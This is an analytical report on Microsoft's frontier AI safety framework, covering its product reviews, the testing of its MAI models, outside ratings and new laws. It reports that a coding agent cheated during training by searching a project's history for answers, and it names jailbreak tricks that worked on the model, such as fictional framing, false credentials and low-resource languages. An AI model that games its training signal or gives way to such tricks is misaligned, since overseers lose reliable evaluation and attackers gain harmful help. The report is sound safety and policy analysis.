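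The delay of about ten months shows that Microsoft can hold back a flagship feature even after announcing it and making plans with computer manufacturers. But a database containing nearly everything a person has read or typed is an obvious target, and designers are supposed to find this kind of weakness through threat modelling early in the Security Development Lifecycle. Either Microsoft's reviewers missed the problem, or they noticed it and could not get it fixed before the announcement.

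### An Israeli military customer

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Employees had been protesting for months against the company's contracts with the Israeli military, and Microsoft had dismissed some of the protesters.

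In May 2025 Microsoft said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired outside lawyers for a new inquiry. In September Brad Smith told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

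Microsoft's response hurt the company commercially and politically, and few technology companies have taken a similar step against an allied government. But journalists discovered the misuse after the customer had been using the services for years. Smith explained that Microsoft does not look at customers' content, and that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not see.

There is good reason to protect ordinary customers' privacy, but doing so limits the monitoring that the frontier framework partly relies on. If Microsoft's agreements prevent it from examining what a powerful customer is doing, it must rely more on the model's refusals and on its decision whether to accept the customer.

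### Small refusals and large launches

The cases differ in how much Microsoft had to give up and who first raised the problem:

| Case | What was at stake | Who raised the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and city cameras, reported in 2019 | Individual contracts | Microsoft | Declined |
| Synthetic voice | A specialist service | Microsoft's reviewers | Restricted access |
| Emotion recognition, 2022 | A minor cloud feature | Experts inside and outside | Withdrawn within a year |
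| Test in India, 2022 | Preparation for a flagship | Users | Approved afterwards |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | A flagship launch | Early testers, OpenAI and then the press | Launched, then limited |
| Copilot Designer, 2024 | A widely used product | An employee | Kept available, with some prompts blocked |
| Windows Recall, 2024 | A flagship launch | Outside security researchers | Delayed and redesigned |
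| Grok 4, 2025 | Another developer's model | The public, then Microsoft's testers | Reportedly delayed |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | An important customer | Journalists, after staff protests | Some services cut off |

Microsoft found it easiest to say no when little of its business was at stake. When it refuses a police agency, it loses one contract, and it can refuse before engineers have built anything. Stopping a flagship launch is harder because by then Microsoft has announced a date and spent a great deal of money, and competitors may be about to release something similar.

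The older programme's design may explain part of this pattern. It reviewed particular uses, an approach that suits a single customer's request better than a general chatbot, so reviewers might have struggled with Bing even without commercial pressure.

Poor detection does not fully explain the failures either. Before Bing's launch, Microsoft had complaints on its own forum and a reported warning from OpenAI. Jones had warned it about the image generator, and the Deployment Safety Board learned about the test in India before the wider release. In these cases, someone connected to Microsoft had relevant information but it did not change the decision, a problem that more biologists or better benchmarks would not solve.

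These cases involved present-day harm, and executives might behave differently if a test showed that a model could help kill thousands of people. The framework also gives them a clearer rule than they had in 2023. But if assessors disagree about a model's rating and a launch is a week away, executives will be in much the same position as they were with Bing.

### What stays out of sight

The public record probably makes Microsoft's internal process look worse than it is. Suppose Microsoft's reviewers find 95 of every 100 serious problems before release and the company discloses two of them, while outsiders find and publish the other five. The public would then know of seven problems, five of them found by outsiders, and would not know about the 93 others that Microsoft had dealt with.

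Outsiders would also not notice if reviewers persuaded a team to postpone a product that Microsoft had not yet announced. The lack of a public case in which reviewers stopped a flagship product is therefore only moderate evidence that they never have.

Failures that remain secret also create a bias in the other direction. The test in India became public two years later because Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, even though refusing put shares worth about $1.7 million at risk. Few people would take that risk, so other reviews may have been skipped without the public finding out.

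Court documents unsealed in September 2026 show that a Microsoft director had described AI companies' use of news articles for training as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" (Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*). This shows that strong disagreement can exist inside Microsoft for years without appearing in its transparency reports, although the dispute is about copyright rather than safety, and one employee's opinion does not establish that the company broke the law.

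Selection bias explains least well the cases in which Microsoft received a warning and launched anyway, because those warnings failed no matter how many other problems its reviewers solved. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which should give an employee like Jones a clearer way to report a problem. The change will affect a launch only if the person who receives the report has the authority to delay it.

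## How the framework has been applied to Microsoft's own models

The framework applies most directly to models that Microsoft trains itself. Microsoft promises to publish the risk classification of each one it releases, along with information about how it tested the model. It has published detailed accounts of safety testing for two MAI models, but neither includes a risk rating of low, medium, high or critical. For its main reasoning model, Microsoft left out tests for dangerous abilities.

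This may not break the promise, because the framework covers only some models and Microsoft's early ones were probably too small to be included. The estimates in this table come from what Microsoft has disclosed about model size, training data and hardware.

| Model | Announced | Estimated pre-training computation | Published risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | Unknown | None |
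| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | About 7 × 10^24 FLOPs | None |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | July 2026 | Almost certainly below 10^25 | None |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | About 2.5 × 10^25 | Not due before release |

Microsoft also sells MAI models for speech, transcription and images. The framework's thresholds concern weapons, hacking and autonomous work, so they have little bearing on these models. The older programme's reviews are better suited to the models' main risks, such as fraud using a cloned voice.

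### The first MAI language model

Microsoft AI opened its first language model, MAI-1-preview, to public testing on 28 August 2025, six months after publishing the framework. The announcement said training used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors. It did not give the length of the training run, any safety results or a risk level.

At a typical efficiency of 30 percent, that many processors would need about 26 days to perform 10^25 FLOPs and almost nine months to reach 10^26, the framework's trigger at the time, so the model was almost certainly below it. Microsoft had also promised to screen any model that it expected to exceed the existing frontier, but MAI-1-preview ranked only 13th at launch on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The framework probably required nothing of Microsoft for this model, but customers could not tell whether the company had found it exempt or had never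 checked.

### What Microsoft tested in MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1, released to selected customers in June 2026, was a much more serious model. Six fields in Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contain only a note that the provider has not supplied the information. They include the training time, the acceptable use policy and the summary of training data. The card refers readers to a technical paper for safety evaluations.

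That paper, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is more than 100 pages long and unusually open about how the company trained the model. But it states that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and of how much the model would help an attacker were "out of scope for this release". The statement comes in a passage about testing by the AI Red Team and outside firms, so another team may have run these tests, but the paper's safety chapters include no results from them.

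Most of the tests that Microsoft AI did describe measured whether the model refuses harmful requests. One internal benchmark covered eight kinds of harm, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and scored the model on both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. MAI-Thinking-1 balanced the two better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of the eight categories, and weapons was among the categories with the largest gains.

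Microsoft AI also tried about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple disguise for the request | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Several disguises combined | 17.6 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Attacks that adapt or use several turns | 26.8 | 32.3 | 25.1 | 26.4 |

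These are respectable results, especially as the other companies' figures include filters that run alongside their models. But 26.8 percent of the adaptive attacks worked. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Even so, a determined attacker will sometimes get past the refusals, and the damage will then depend on what the model can do. A refusal test can't measure that, which is why the framework calls for elicitation and for a rating before safeguards are considered.

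Human testers at Microsoft AI also ran over 2,170 scenarios during development, each lasting five to ten turns. They found that the same few tricks kept working, such as presenting a request as fiction, claiming a professional qualification, or asking the model to keep expanding an answer it had at first hedged. After engineers used the findings in further training, the attack success rate across the highest-priority problems fell by roughly 22 percent relative to its original level. The AI Red Team and outside firms also found that the model gave answers in languages such as Yoruba, Khmer and Burmese that it reliably refused to give in English. Extra training data closed much of this gap.

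This is the older programme's method of finding a harmful behaviour, changing the product and testing again. The paper defines safety as being helpful within Microsoft's policies, citing a company document from 2022, the year of the second Responsible AI Standard.

Microsoft AI also built this idea into training. A scoring model based on human preferences gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 percent of the answers that broke company policy. The engineers therefore gave any answer that broke policy the lowest possible reward, however well written it was. It is useful for a product team to have learned not to trade safety for quality, but the rule only works for dangers that the policy judges can recognise.

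The testing fits the model's abilities less well. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 as a coding agent on software projects where it could edit files and run commands, and now promotes it for that purpose. But the company's internal testers did not examine the model's use of tools. When the model entered public preview in August, *MAI-Thinking-1*, its entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, warned that the model had not been evaluated for fully autonomous work on untrusted material without human oversight or similar controls. It left customers responsible for securing any tools they connect. The entry refers to a numbered section on languages that isn't on the page, so a fuller card may exist, perhaps with a rating.

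The paper contains some evidence about loss of control, although Microsoft AI doesn't present it that way. During training, the coding agent sometimes searched a project's history for the solution instead of working it out. The engineers deleted the later history, hid the tests, and used other AI models to watch for cheating. They also ran the agent in containers cut off from the network by default. These are sensible precautions, and similar ones would be useful with a more dangerous model. But the cheating was a problem for the engineers mainly because it spoiled the training signal, and the paper does not discuss what such behaviour might mean for a more capable successor.

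### Whether MAI-Thinking-1 was large enough

A standard rule of thumb for the computation used in pre-training is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns. MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters, and Microsoft AI trained its base model on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOPs

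A second phase of 3.55 trillion tokens adds about 0.7 × 10^24, for a total of roughly 7 × 10^24.

The paper's hardware figures provide a check on the first estimate. The main run used 8,192 processors at about 20 percent of their maximum speed, which is 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each. Failures and delays took up 51 hours, a tenth of the run's total length, leaving about 459 productive hours. Multiplying these figures gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOPs for the main phase, close to the first estimate.

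Microsoft AI does not say how much computation it used for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This stage would need to add about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs to bring the model's total to 10^25. The company's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 processors of a newer type. If their maximum speed is the same as the older type's, they would add that much in two weeks at 20 percent efficiency, or in two months at 5 percent. Most of them were generating answers for the model to learn from, which is usually less efficient. But Microsoft AI also trained three specialist models before combining them, and carried over what the model had learned in earlier runs, so the total could be well above that of one job.

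The different rules give these answers:

| Rule | Does it cover MAI-Thinking-1? |
|---|---|
| 2025 framework: more than 10^26 FLOPs of pre-training | No, by a factor of about 14 |
| 2025 framework: expected to go beyond the frontier | Probably not |
| 2026 framework, through the EU's AI Act: more than 10^25 FLOPs | Not on pre-training alone; possibly with reinforcement learning |
| 2026 framework, through California's law: more than 10^26 FLOPs | Almost certainly not |

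The third row is the relevant one because the 2026 framework was in force when Microsoft released the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model's computation total includes all the work meant to improve it before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Much of the reinforcement learning therefore seems to count, though only Microsoft knows the total.

There is a good case that MAI-Thinking-1 needed only light testing. Microsoft AI writes that the model "does not lead the field", and the published scores support this. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 90.1 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 55.4 percent on a hard test of software engineering, compared with 84.2 and 52.8 percent for MAI-Thinking-1. Someone seeking help with a weapon could already get a model that scored higher on both tests, without Microsoft's refusals or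 monitoring.

However, this doesn't explain why Microsoft said nothing. It could have used one sentence in the model card to say that MAI-Thinking-1 was outside the framework, or that it had passed the first screen, and why. That would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

The best evidence that Microsoft tests its own models for severe risks comes from a much smaller model. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released on 27 July 2026, is a specialised version of one of Microsoft's coding models, with 5 billion active parameters. It works inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models to scan software, where it helps find, check and repair security flaws. According to its model card, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, the model is available only to MDASH customers that Microsoft has reviewed and approved.

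The AI Red Team assessed the finished model in four parts:

1. It ran benchmarks for malware writing, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits and carrying out long tasks. The model had no access to the internet or to working company systems.
2. An automated system attacked the model's safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations.
3. Microsoft's security experts tried to get the most out of the model by hand. They also put it into realistic attack scenarios to see whether several modest outputs could add up to something dangerous.
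4. An independent outside firm made its own assessment and reported no critical-severity findings.

This is much closer to the framework's deeper assessment than anything Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1. It includes elicitation, outside scrutiny and direct tests of a dangerous ability. Microsoft also trained the model to forget material that could help with harms unrelated to its job, such as making weapons, and set it to be cautious with ambiguous requests. The company says it may loosen this setting as it learns how customers use the model.

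The published scores are harder to interpret:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Understanding threats; analysing malware | 0.553; 0.33 |
| CRSBench | Complete systems for finding and fixing flaws | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for operating-system kernels, other programs and browsers | 0 in all three |
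| CyberGym, within MDASH | Analysing flaws in 188 real software projects | 95.95%, up from 88.4% |

Microsoft ran these benchmarks on the release version, whose safety training discourages it from attacking anything. The zeros on ExploitGym may therefore reflect that training rather than an inability to write the exploits. Under the framework, assessors rate a model before applying safeguards, so they would need the score of a version without this training. The experts doing elicitation may have such results, but the card contains none. The outside firm's finding is also narrow, because "no critical-severity findings" doesn't rule out serious ones at the next level down.

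The CyberGym result comes from the whole of MDASH, after Microsoft replaced 80 percent of MDASH's models with this one. The share of failed tasks fell from 11.6 to about 4 percent, a large improvement for defenders. The result is weaker evidence of what a thief could do with the model alone.

Microsoft could have translated all this into a rating. The level would be medium if its testers found that the model partly automates simple intrusions for an unskilled attacker, and high if it gives such a person meaningful help with a highly disruptive attack. With a high rating, Microsoft would have had to show that restricted access and monitoring brought the risk back down. The approval process suggests that the company took the possibility of a high rating seriously, but readers cannot tell from the card which level applied.

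Again, the framework may not have required a rating. A model with 5 billion active parameters would need over 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOPs, about ten times as many as MAI-Thinking-1's base model used. Microsoft probably did this testing because the model was built for hacking-related work and the company's security staff knew what could go wrong. That is to the older culture's credit. The testing also shows that a compute threshold is a poor way to identify the models that need study, since the smaller of the two models had the more obvious potential for misuse.

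Microsoft replaced the model within four months with MAI Cyber 2 Flash, announced on 17 November 2026 as one of seven new models, along with successors to its coding models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that the new cyber model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, another security benchmark, at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. The low price helps companies that want to scan all their code, but it would equally help an attacker who got hold of the model, so a clear cyber rating matters more for this model than for its predecessor.

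### MAI-Base-2 crosses the European threshold

MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft finished pre-training in October 2026, is the framework's first clear test among MAI models. It is a base model, which engineers train further to make a product. Microsoft AI (2026) announced it in "Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI".

The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* adds that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 processors of the type used for MAI-Thinking-1. If they again ran at about 20 percent of their maximum speed, the total was:

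16,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.2 × 38 days ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs

Allowing for some lost time, 2.5 × 10^25 is a fair estimate. Efficiency would have to be below 8 percent for the total to miss 10^25, or above 76 percent for it to reach 10^26. Neither is likely, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed efficiency.

A product built on MAI-Base-2 and sold in Europe would therefore fall under the EU's rules for the most capable models, and so under the 2026 framework. The model used only about a quarter of the computation needed to meet the 2025 trigger. In this case the revision strengthened Microsoft's commitment, because the company must screen the model regardless of how capable it expects the model to be. Microsoft should already have carried out the first screen, partway through pre-training.

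The model also needs a deeper assessment if it shows "frontier capabilities", a term that Microsoft no longer defines. The company's own claims suggest that it does. In October, Mustafa Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a quarter of the training computation. His public claim a month later was more modest. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the model's score on an OpenAI test as 0.819 and placed it "in the same ballpark" as its rival. The test measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, so MAI-Base-2 is near the frontier rather than beyond it.

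Under the 2025 definition, which covered only models beyond the frontier, Microsoft could have argued that no deeper assessment was needed. That argument would be much harder to make now that Microsoft has presented the model to employees and the public as a match for one of OpenAI's. A base model's prediction score doesn't establish that the finished product will be dangerous, which is why the framework requires another screen after post-training.

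Suleyman published the score in response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wanted developers to report this measure and agree on limits that they would not cross until methods for monitoring AI had caught up. Faisal describes Microsoft as the first company to respond. Reporting a score is a useful first step, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to a limit.

Microsoft does not have to publish a classification until it decides to release a model. MAI-Thinking-1 was still the reasoning model on its website at the November launch. When a successor based on MAI-Base-2 goes on sale, Microsoft will no longer be able to cite the model's size as the reason for a missing risk level.

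### The draft code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its MAI models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) introduced the draft, and the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is on the division's website. The name comes from Suleyman's idea of a "humanist superintelligence".

The consultation came after the release of both MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, so the code can't have been a settled rule for either. Microsoft AI had already stated some of the principles behind the code when it launched MAI-Thinking-1, writing that its models must remain "subordinate technologies under human control" and must not refuse legitimate requests in the name of safety.

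The Responsible AI Standard and the framework are rules for Microsoft's employees, whereas a code of conduct describes how a model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents of this kind and use them in training. Microsoft AI could do the same, since its training already uses AI judges to score answers against company policy.

Such a code would be most useful for loss of control, where the framework still has no thresholds. If the code included a rule that a model must never resist being shut down, for instance, testers could check whether the model obeys. But a model may follow the code in every test and still have the knowledge to help make a weapon, which someone could extract by removing the training that makes it follow the code. Microsoft would therefore still need to assess capabilities after adopting the code. It has invited public comment, but it is not bound by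 the code until it adopts a final text.

### Models that Microsoft hosts

The most capable models that Microsoft sells come from other developers, and the framework doesn't cover them unless Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them. This exclusion would apply even if a new model from another developer reached the framework's high level for autonomy, which begins at the ability to do several days' worth of general work.

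If Microsoft had trained such a model, it would have to bring the rating down to medium before release. When OpenAI or Anthropic trains one, that company assesses it under its own framework and thresholds. Microsoft then reviews the products it builds with the model under the Responsible AI Standard, and its AI Red Team may also test the model. The same ability could therefore stop the release of a Microsoft model but not one from OpenAI or Anthropic, even though customers can buy both from the same catalogue.

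There are good reasons to give the developer the main responsibility. It controls the weights and training data, can test versions without safeguards, and can stop training if something goes wrong. Repeating every biological weapons test at each cloud company would take up the time of scarce specialists. The EU's law similarly puts the heaviest duties on whoever trains the model.

However, the arrangement depends on the developer doing its part. In January 2025 Microsoft added R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, to its catalogue. Microsoft said it had red-teamed R1 and evaluated its safety, but the framework it published days later did not require this for hosted models. The reported delay of Grok 4 likewise suggests that Microsoft will sometimes hold back another company's model at its own discretion.

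It is harder to say who is responsible for assessing a system that combines several models. MDASH gets its best results when MAI-Cyber-1-Flash works with other models, and the model card presents MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as a cheaper alternative to outside developers' models. An outside developer can test its own model but may know little about how MDASH uses it. Only Microsoft can test the whole system, but its framework rates the risk of individual models.

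## Whether early process, law or model capability explains the framework

The Seoul pledge is the best explanation for the first version of Microsoft's frontier framework, and new laws explain most of the changes in the second. If years of responsible AI work prepare a company for catastrophic risk, companies with a long record of such work should have better frameworks than others, and should probably have written them sooner. Microsoft fits this prediction poorly. Outside assessors placed its 2025 framework in the middle of the field, and three other developers had published theirs by the time Microsoft signed the pledge.

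### Outside ratings

The most detailed grades come from Stelling and colleagues, who gave Microsoft's 2025 framework 18 percent. This was exactly the median, and it tied Microsoft with Amazon for sixth place among 12 companies. The overall score is the average of four parts:

| Part | Microsoft | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
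| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Microsoft tied for last on risk identification. The assessors found no sign of risk modelling in the 2025 text and no justification for its choice of dangers. Microsoft's best marks were for governance. It scored higher than any other company for describing its governance structure (90 percent) and for internal audit (50 percent), and it was the only one to name senior executives as owners of the risks.

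Stelling and colleagues point out that Microsoft already had audit procedures and whistleblowing channels. This is good independent evidence that an established company can reuse what it has. But large listed companies normally have internal audit, so Aether and the Office of Responsible AI deserve little credit for it. The reuse wasn't automatic either, since Amazon and Meta scored zero on internal audit.

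These grades are for a version of the framework that Microsoft has since replaced. The 2026 version describes risk modelling, and if that raised the risk identification score to Meta's 23 percent, Microsoft's overall score would be about 22 percent. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so Microsoft's score may no longer be 18 percent.

A second comparison is more favourable to Microsoft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the same 12 companies' policies for nine features, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of frontier frameworks. Microsoft's 2025 framework had all nine, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Emirati company G42. Because the comparison records only whether each feature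 is present, it is evidence that Microsoft's document was complete, but not of how it ranks against the other five.

Microsoft did better in a study of broader promises. In July 2023, it and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on testing, security, watermarks and research on bias. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Microsoft met 22 of the 30, or 73.3 percent, and ranked fourth. The average was 53 percent.

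Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for red teaming that covered every danger named in the commitments, including weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems. Microsoft had therefore published no evidence of testing across that whole range two months before its framework appeared. It also missed the indicator for empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority. Google met this indicator, and so did Inflection, the start-up that Mustafa Suleyman ran before joining Microsoft.

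That second result looks harsh for a company with an Office of Responsible AI and hundreds of staff on the subject. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all decisions, and Wang and colleagues describe this commitment as one of the vaguest. But the indicator covers the authority to deal with risks, which is also the weak point in Microsoft's conduct before the Bing launch.

Two other assessments add little about Microsoft itself. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed academic criteria when only four companies, not including Microsoft, had published frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies on the Seoul pledge in February 2025. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including Microsoft, and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds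 AI Companies Fell Short*.

The best-known index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Published in July, it grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, chose them mainly because they had deployed the most capable models, using a public leaderboard from April. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered eight companies and also omitted Microsoft. The rule makes sense for an index of frontier developers, but it leaves Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of frontier models, without a grade because other companies trained the best models it sells.

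### Six developers compared

The table compares Microsoft with five other American developers. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks alone. These grades aren't fully independent of the SaferAI scores, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators, though its own panel did the grading.

| Company | Early ethics process | First framework | SaferAI score | White House score | 2026 index |
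|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aether since 2016 or 2017, central office since 2019 | February 2025 | 18% | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Google | AI principles and project reviews since 2018 | May 2024 | 20% | 76.7% | C |
| Meta | Responsible AI team, broken up in November 2023 | February 2025 | 21% | 66.7% | C- |
| Amazon | No company-wide process as old and well documented as Microsoft's | February 2025 | 18% | 66.7% | Not graded |
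| Anthropic | Founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose | September 2023 | 34% | 80.0% | B- |
| OpenAI | Founded in 2015 to make advanced AI benefit everyone | December 2023 | 33% | 83.3% | C+ |

The fairest comparison is among the four older technology companies. Microsoft and Google, which kept their early programmes, average 19 percent on the SaferAI scale, while Meta and Amazon average 19.5 percent. On governance alone, where an early programme should help most, Microsoft and Google average 18.5 percent and Meta and Amazon average 18 percent. Microsoft has the highest governance score of the four, but Google has the lowest.

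Meta fits the maturation argument least well. It broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of its members to other groups. Fifteen months later it published a framework that Stelling and colleagues rated slightly above Microsoft's and considered the best of the 12 for risk modelling. The former team members may have contributed from their new posts, so Meta hadn't necessarily lost their experience. Even so, a company can evidently write an average framework without a standing ethics office.

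G42's result supports the same conclusion. It came third with 24 percent, and SaferAI says it contributed to the writing of G42's framework. Advice from people who know what a framework should contain may improve its text more than years of reviewing products.

The early starters, Microsoft and Google, have somewhat higher scores on the White House commitments. They average 75 percent, while Meta and Amazon average 66.7 percent, a gap of two or three indicators out of 30. The commitments cover privacy, child protection and content labelling as well as severe risks. If the older programmes taught companies mainly about present-day harm, one would expect roughly this result, with early starters ahead on the commitments but not on frontier frameworks.

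Four older companies are too few to settle the matter statistically. If early process made no difference, two early starters would still take the top two places one time in six. The categories are also crude. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in the same year that Meta broke up its responsible AI team, and Google parted with the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Microsoft could also have better procedures than Meta but describe them less well.

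### Founding mission and frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure in the table. They also share two characteristics unrelated to having an ethics office: both began with a stated concern about very advanced AI, and both train some of the world's most capable models.

These two explanations are hard to separate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the three Seoul signatories that already had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three trained frontier models, and DeepMind's founders had also worried about advanced AI from the start. None of these six companies has a safety mission but no frontier models.

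Companies outside the six show that neither characteristic is enough. xAI trains frontier models and talks about existential risk, but it scored 16 percent. Magic, a small start-up that makes coding models, published its policy in 2024, before Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. It scored 11 percent, so publishing early didn't guarantee a good framework.

Microsoft's history is a partial test of the capability explanation. The company reviewed GPT-4 jointly with OpenAI before release but published no framework of its own until 2025, so handling a powerful model was evidently not enough to produce a public policy. Training one may be different, because the developer has to run the early tests itself.

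Stelling and colleagues suggest three reasons why established companies such as Microsoft and Amazon scored below Anthropic and OpenAI on governance. Governing frontier AI may require different practices from ordinary corporate governance. The established companies may not have made the effort to apply their existing experience to their frameworks. Companies with less capable models may also have faced less pressure to be specific.

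The second and third reasons fit Microsoft better than the first. In 2024 its reviewers were already working out how someone might misuse scientific AI tools, but its 2025 framework barely mentioned risk modelling. That looks like a failure to use what its staff knew. Microsoft also had little to lose from vague thresholds while its contract with OpenAI restricted its own models.

Being at the frontier can also weaken a company's promises. The Future of Life Institute reports in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026 and published its reasons. Microsoft revised its framework the same month and kept its promise to pause.

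This could be a sign of a steadier culture, which would support the maturation argument, but it could equally mean that Microsoft's own models were still too weak for the promise to be hard to keep. The SaferAI scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic's score is for its older policy, which still included the pledge.

### What the three laws require

No law required Microsoft to have a framework in February 2025. The EU's AI Act had been passed, but its duties for general-purpose models didn't yet apply, and neither American law existed. Microsoft knew that European rules were coming, which may have influenced the first version, but the deadline came from the Seoul pledge.

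The pledge alone wasn't enough to produce a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had published none, including Mistral, a French company that also expected to fall under the AI Act. Microsoft deserves some credit for keeping its word, and its existing AI policy staff probably made that easier.

By the time Microsoft revised the framework a year later, it had three sets of rules to consider:

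| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOPs | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs | Much the same as California, after late amendments |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Publish a framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
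| Applies from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a framework that meets the code's standards, along with a report on each covered model. Microsoft signed all three of the code's chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's August 2025 list notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and has no such note for Microsoft. Meta refused to sign the code.

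In California and New York, the fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which Microsoft easily exceeds. California's law, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If Microsoft has a model large enough for the law to apply, it could therefore be fined for breaking a promise in its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

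A million dollars is trivial for Microsoft, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more. The European penalty is much larger, since 3 percent of the company's turnover would be several billion dollars.

### Which changes came from the law

Microsoft's change log explicitly attributes the new scope and the new schedule for reviewing the framework to regulation. Comparing the revisions with the rules shows that the influence went further:

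| Revision in February 2026 | Closest legal source |
|---|---|
| Tracks loss of control | The code names it as a risk to assess, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control |
| Tracks harmful manipulation | The code alone |
| Screens models that the laws cover | All three regimes |
| Counts fine-tuning as substantial above one third of the original computation | European Commission guidelines, which use the same fraction |
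| Describes risk modelling for each danger | The code |
| Reviews the framework every 12 months | The code and California's law |
| Publishes material revisions within 30 days | California's law |
| Repeats the deeper assessment only after a material change | Microsoft cites industry standards |

Microsoft and the Commission match especially closely on fine-tuning. Microsoft's default limit for models of unknown size is a third of 10^25 FLOPs, which is also the Commission's fallback for the most capable models. The two organisations are unlikely to have chosen that figure independently.

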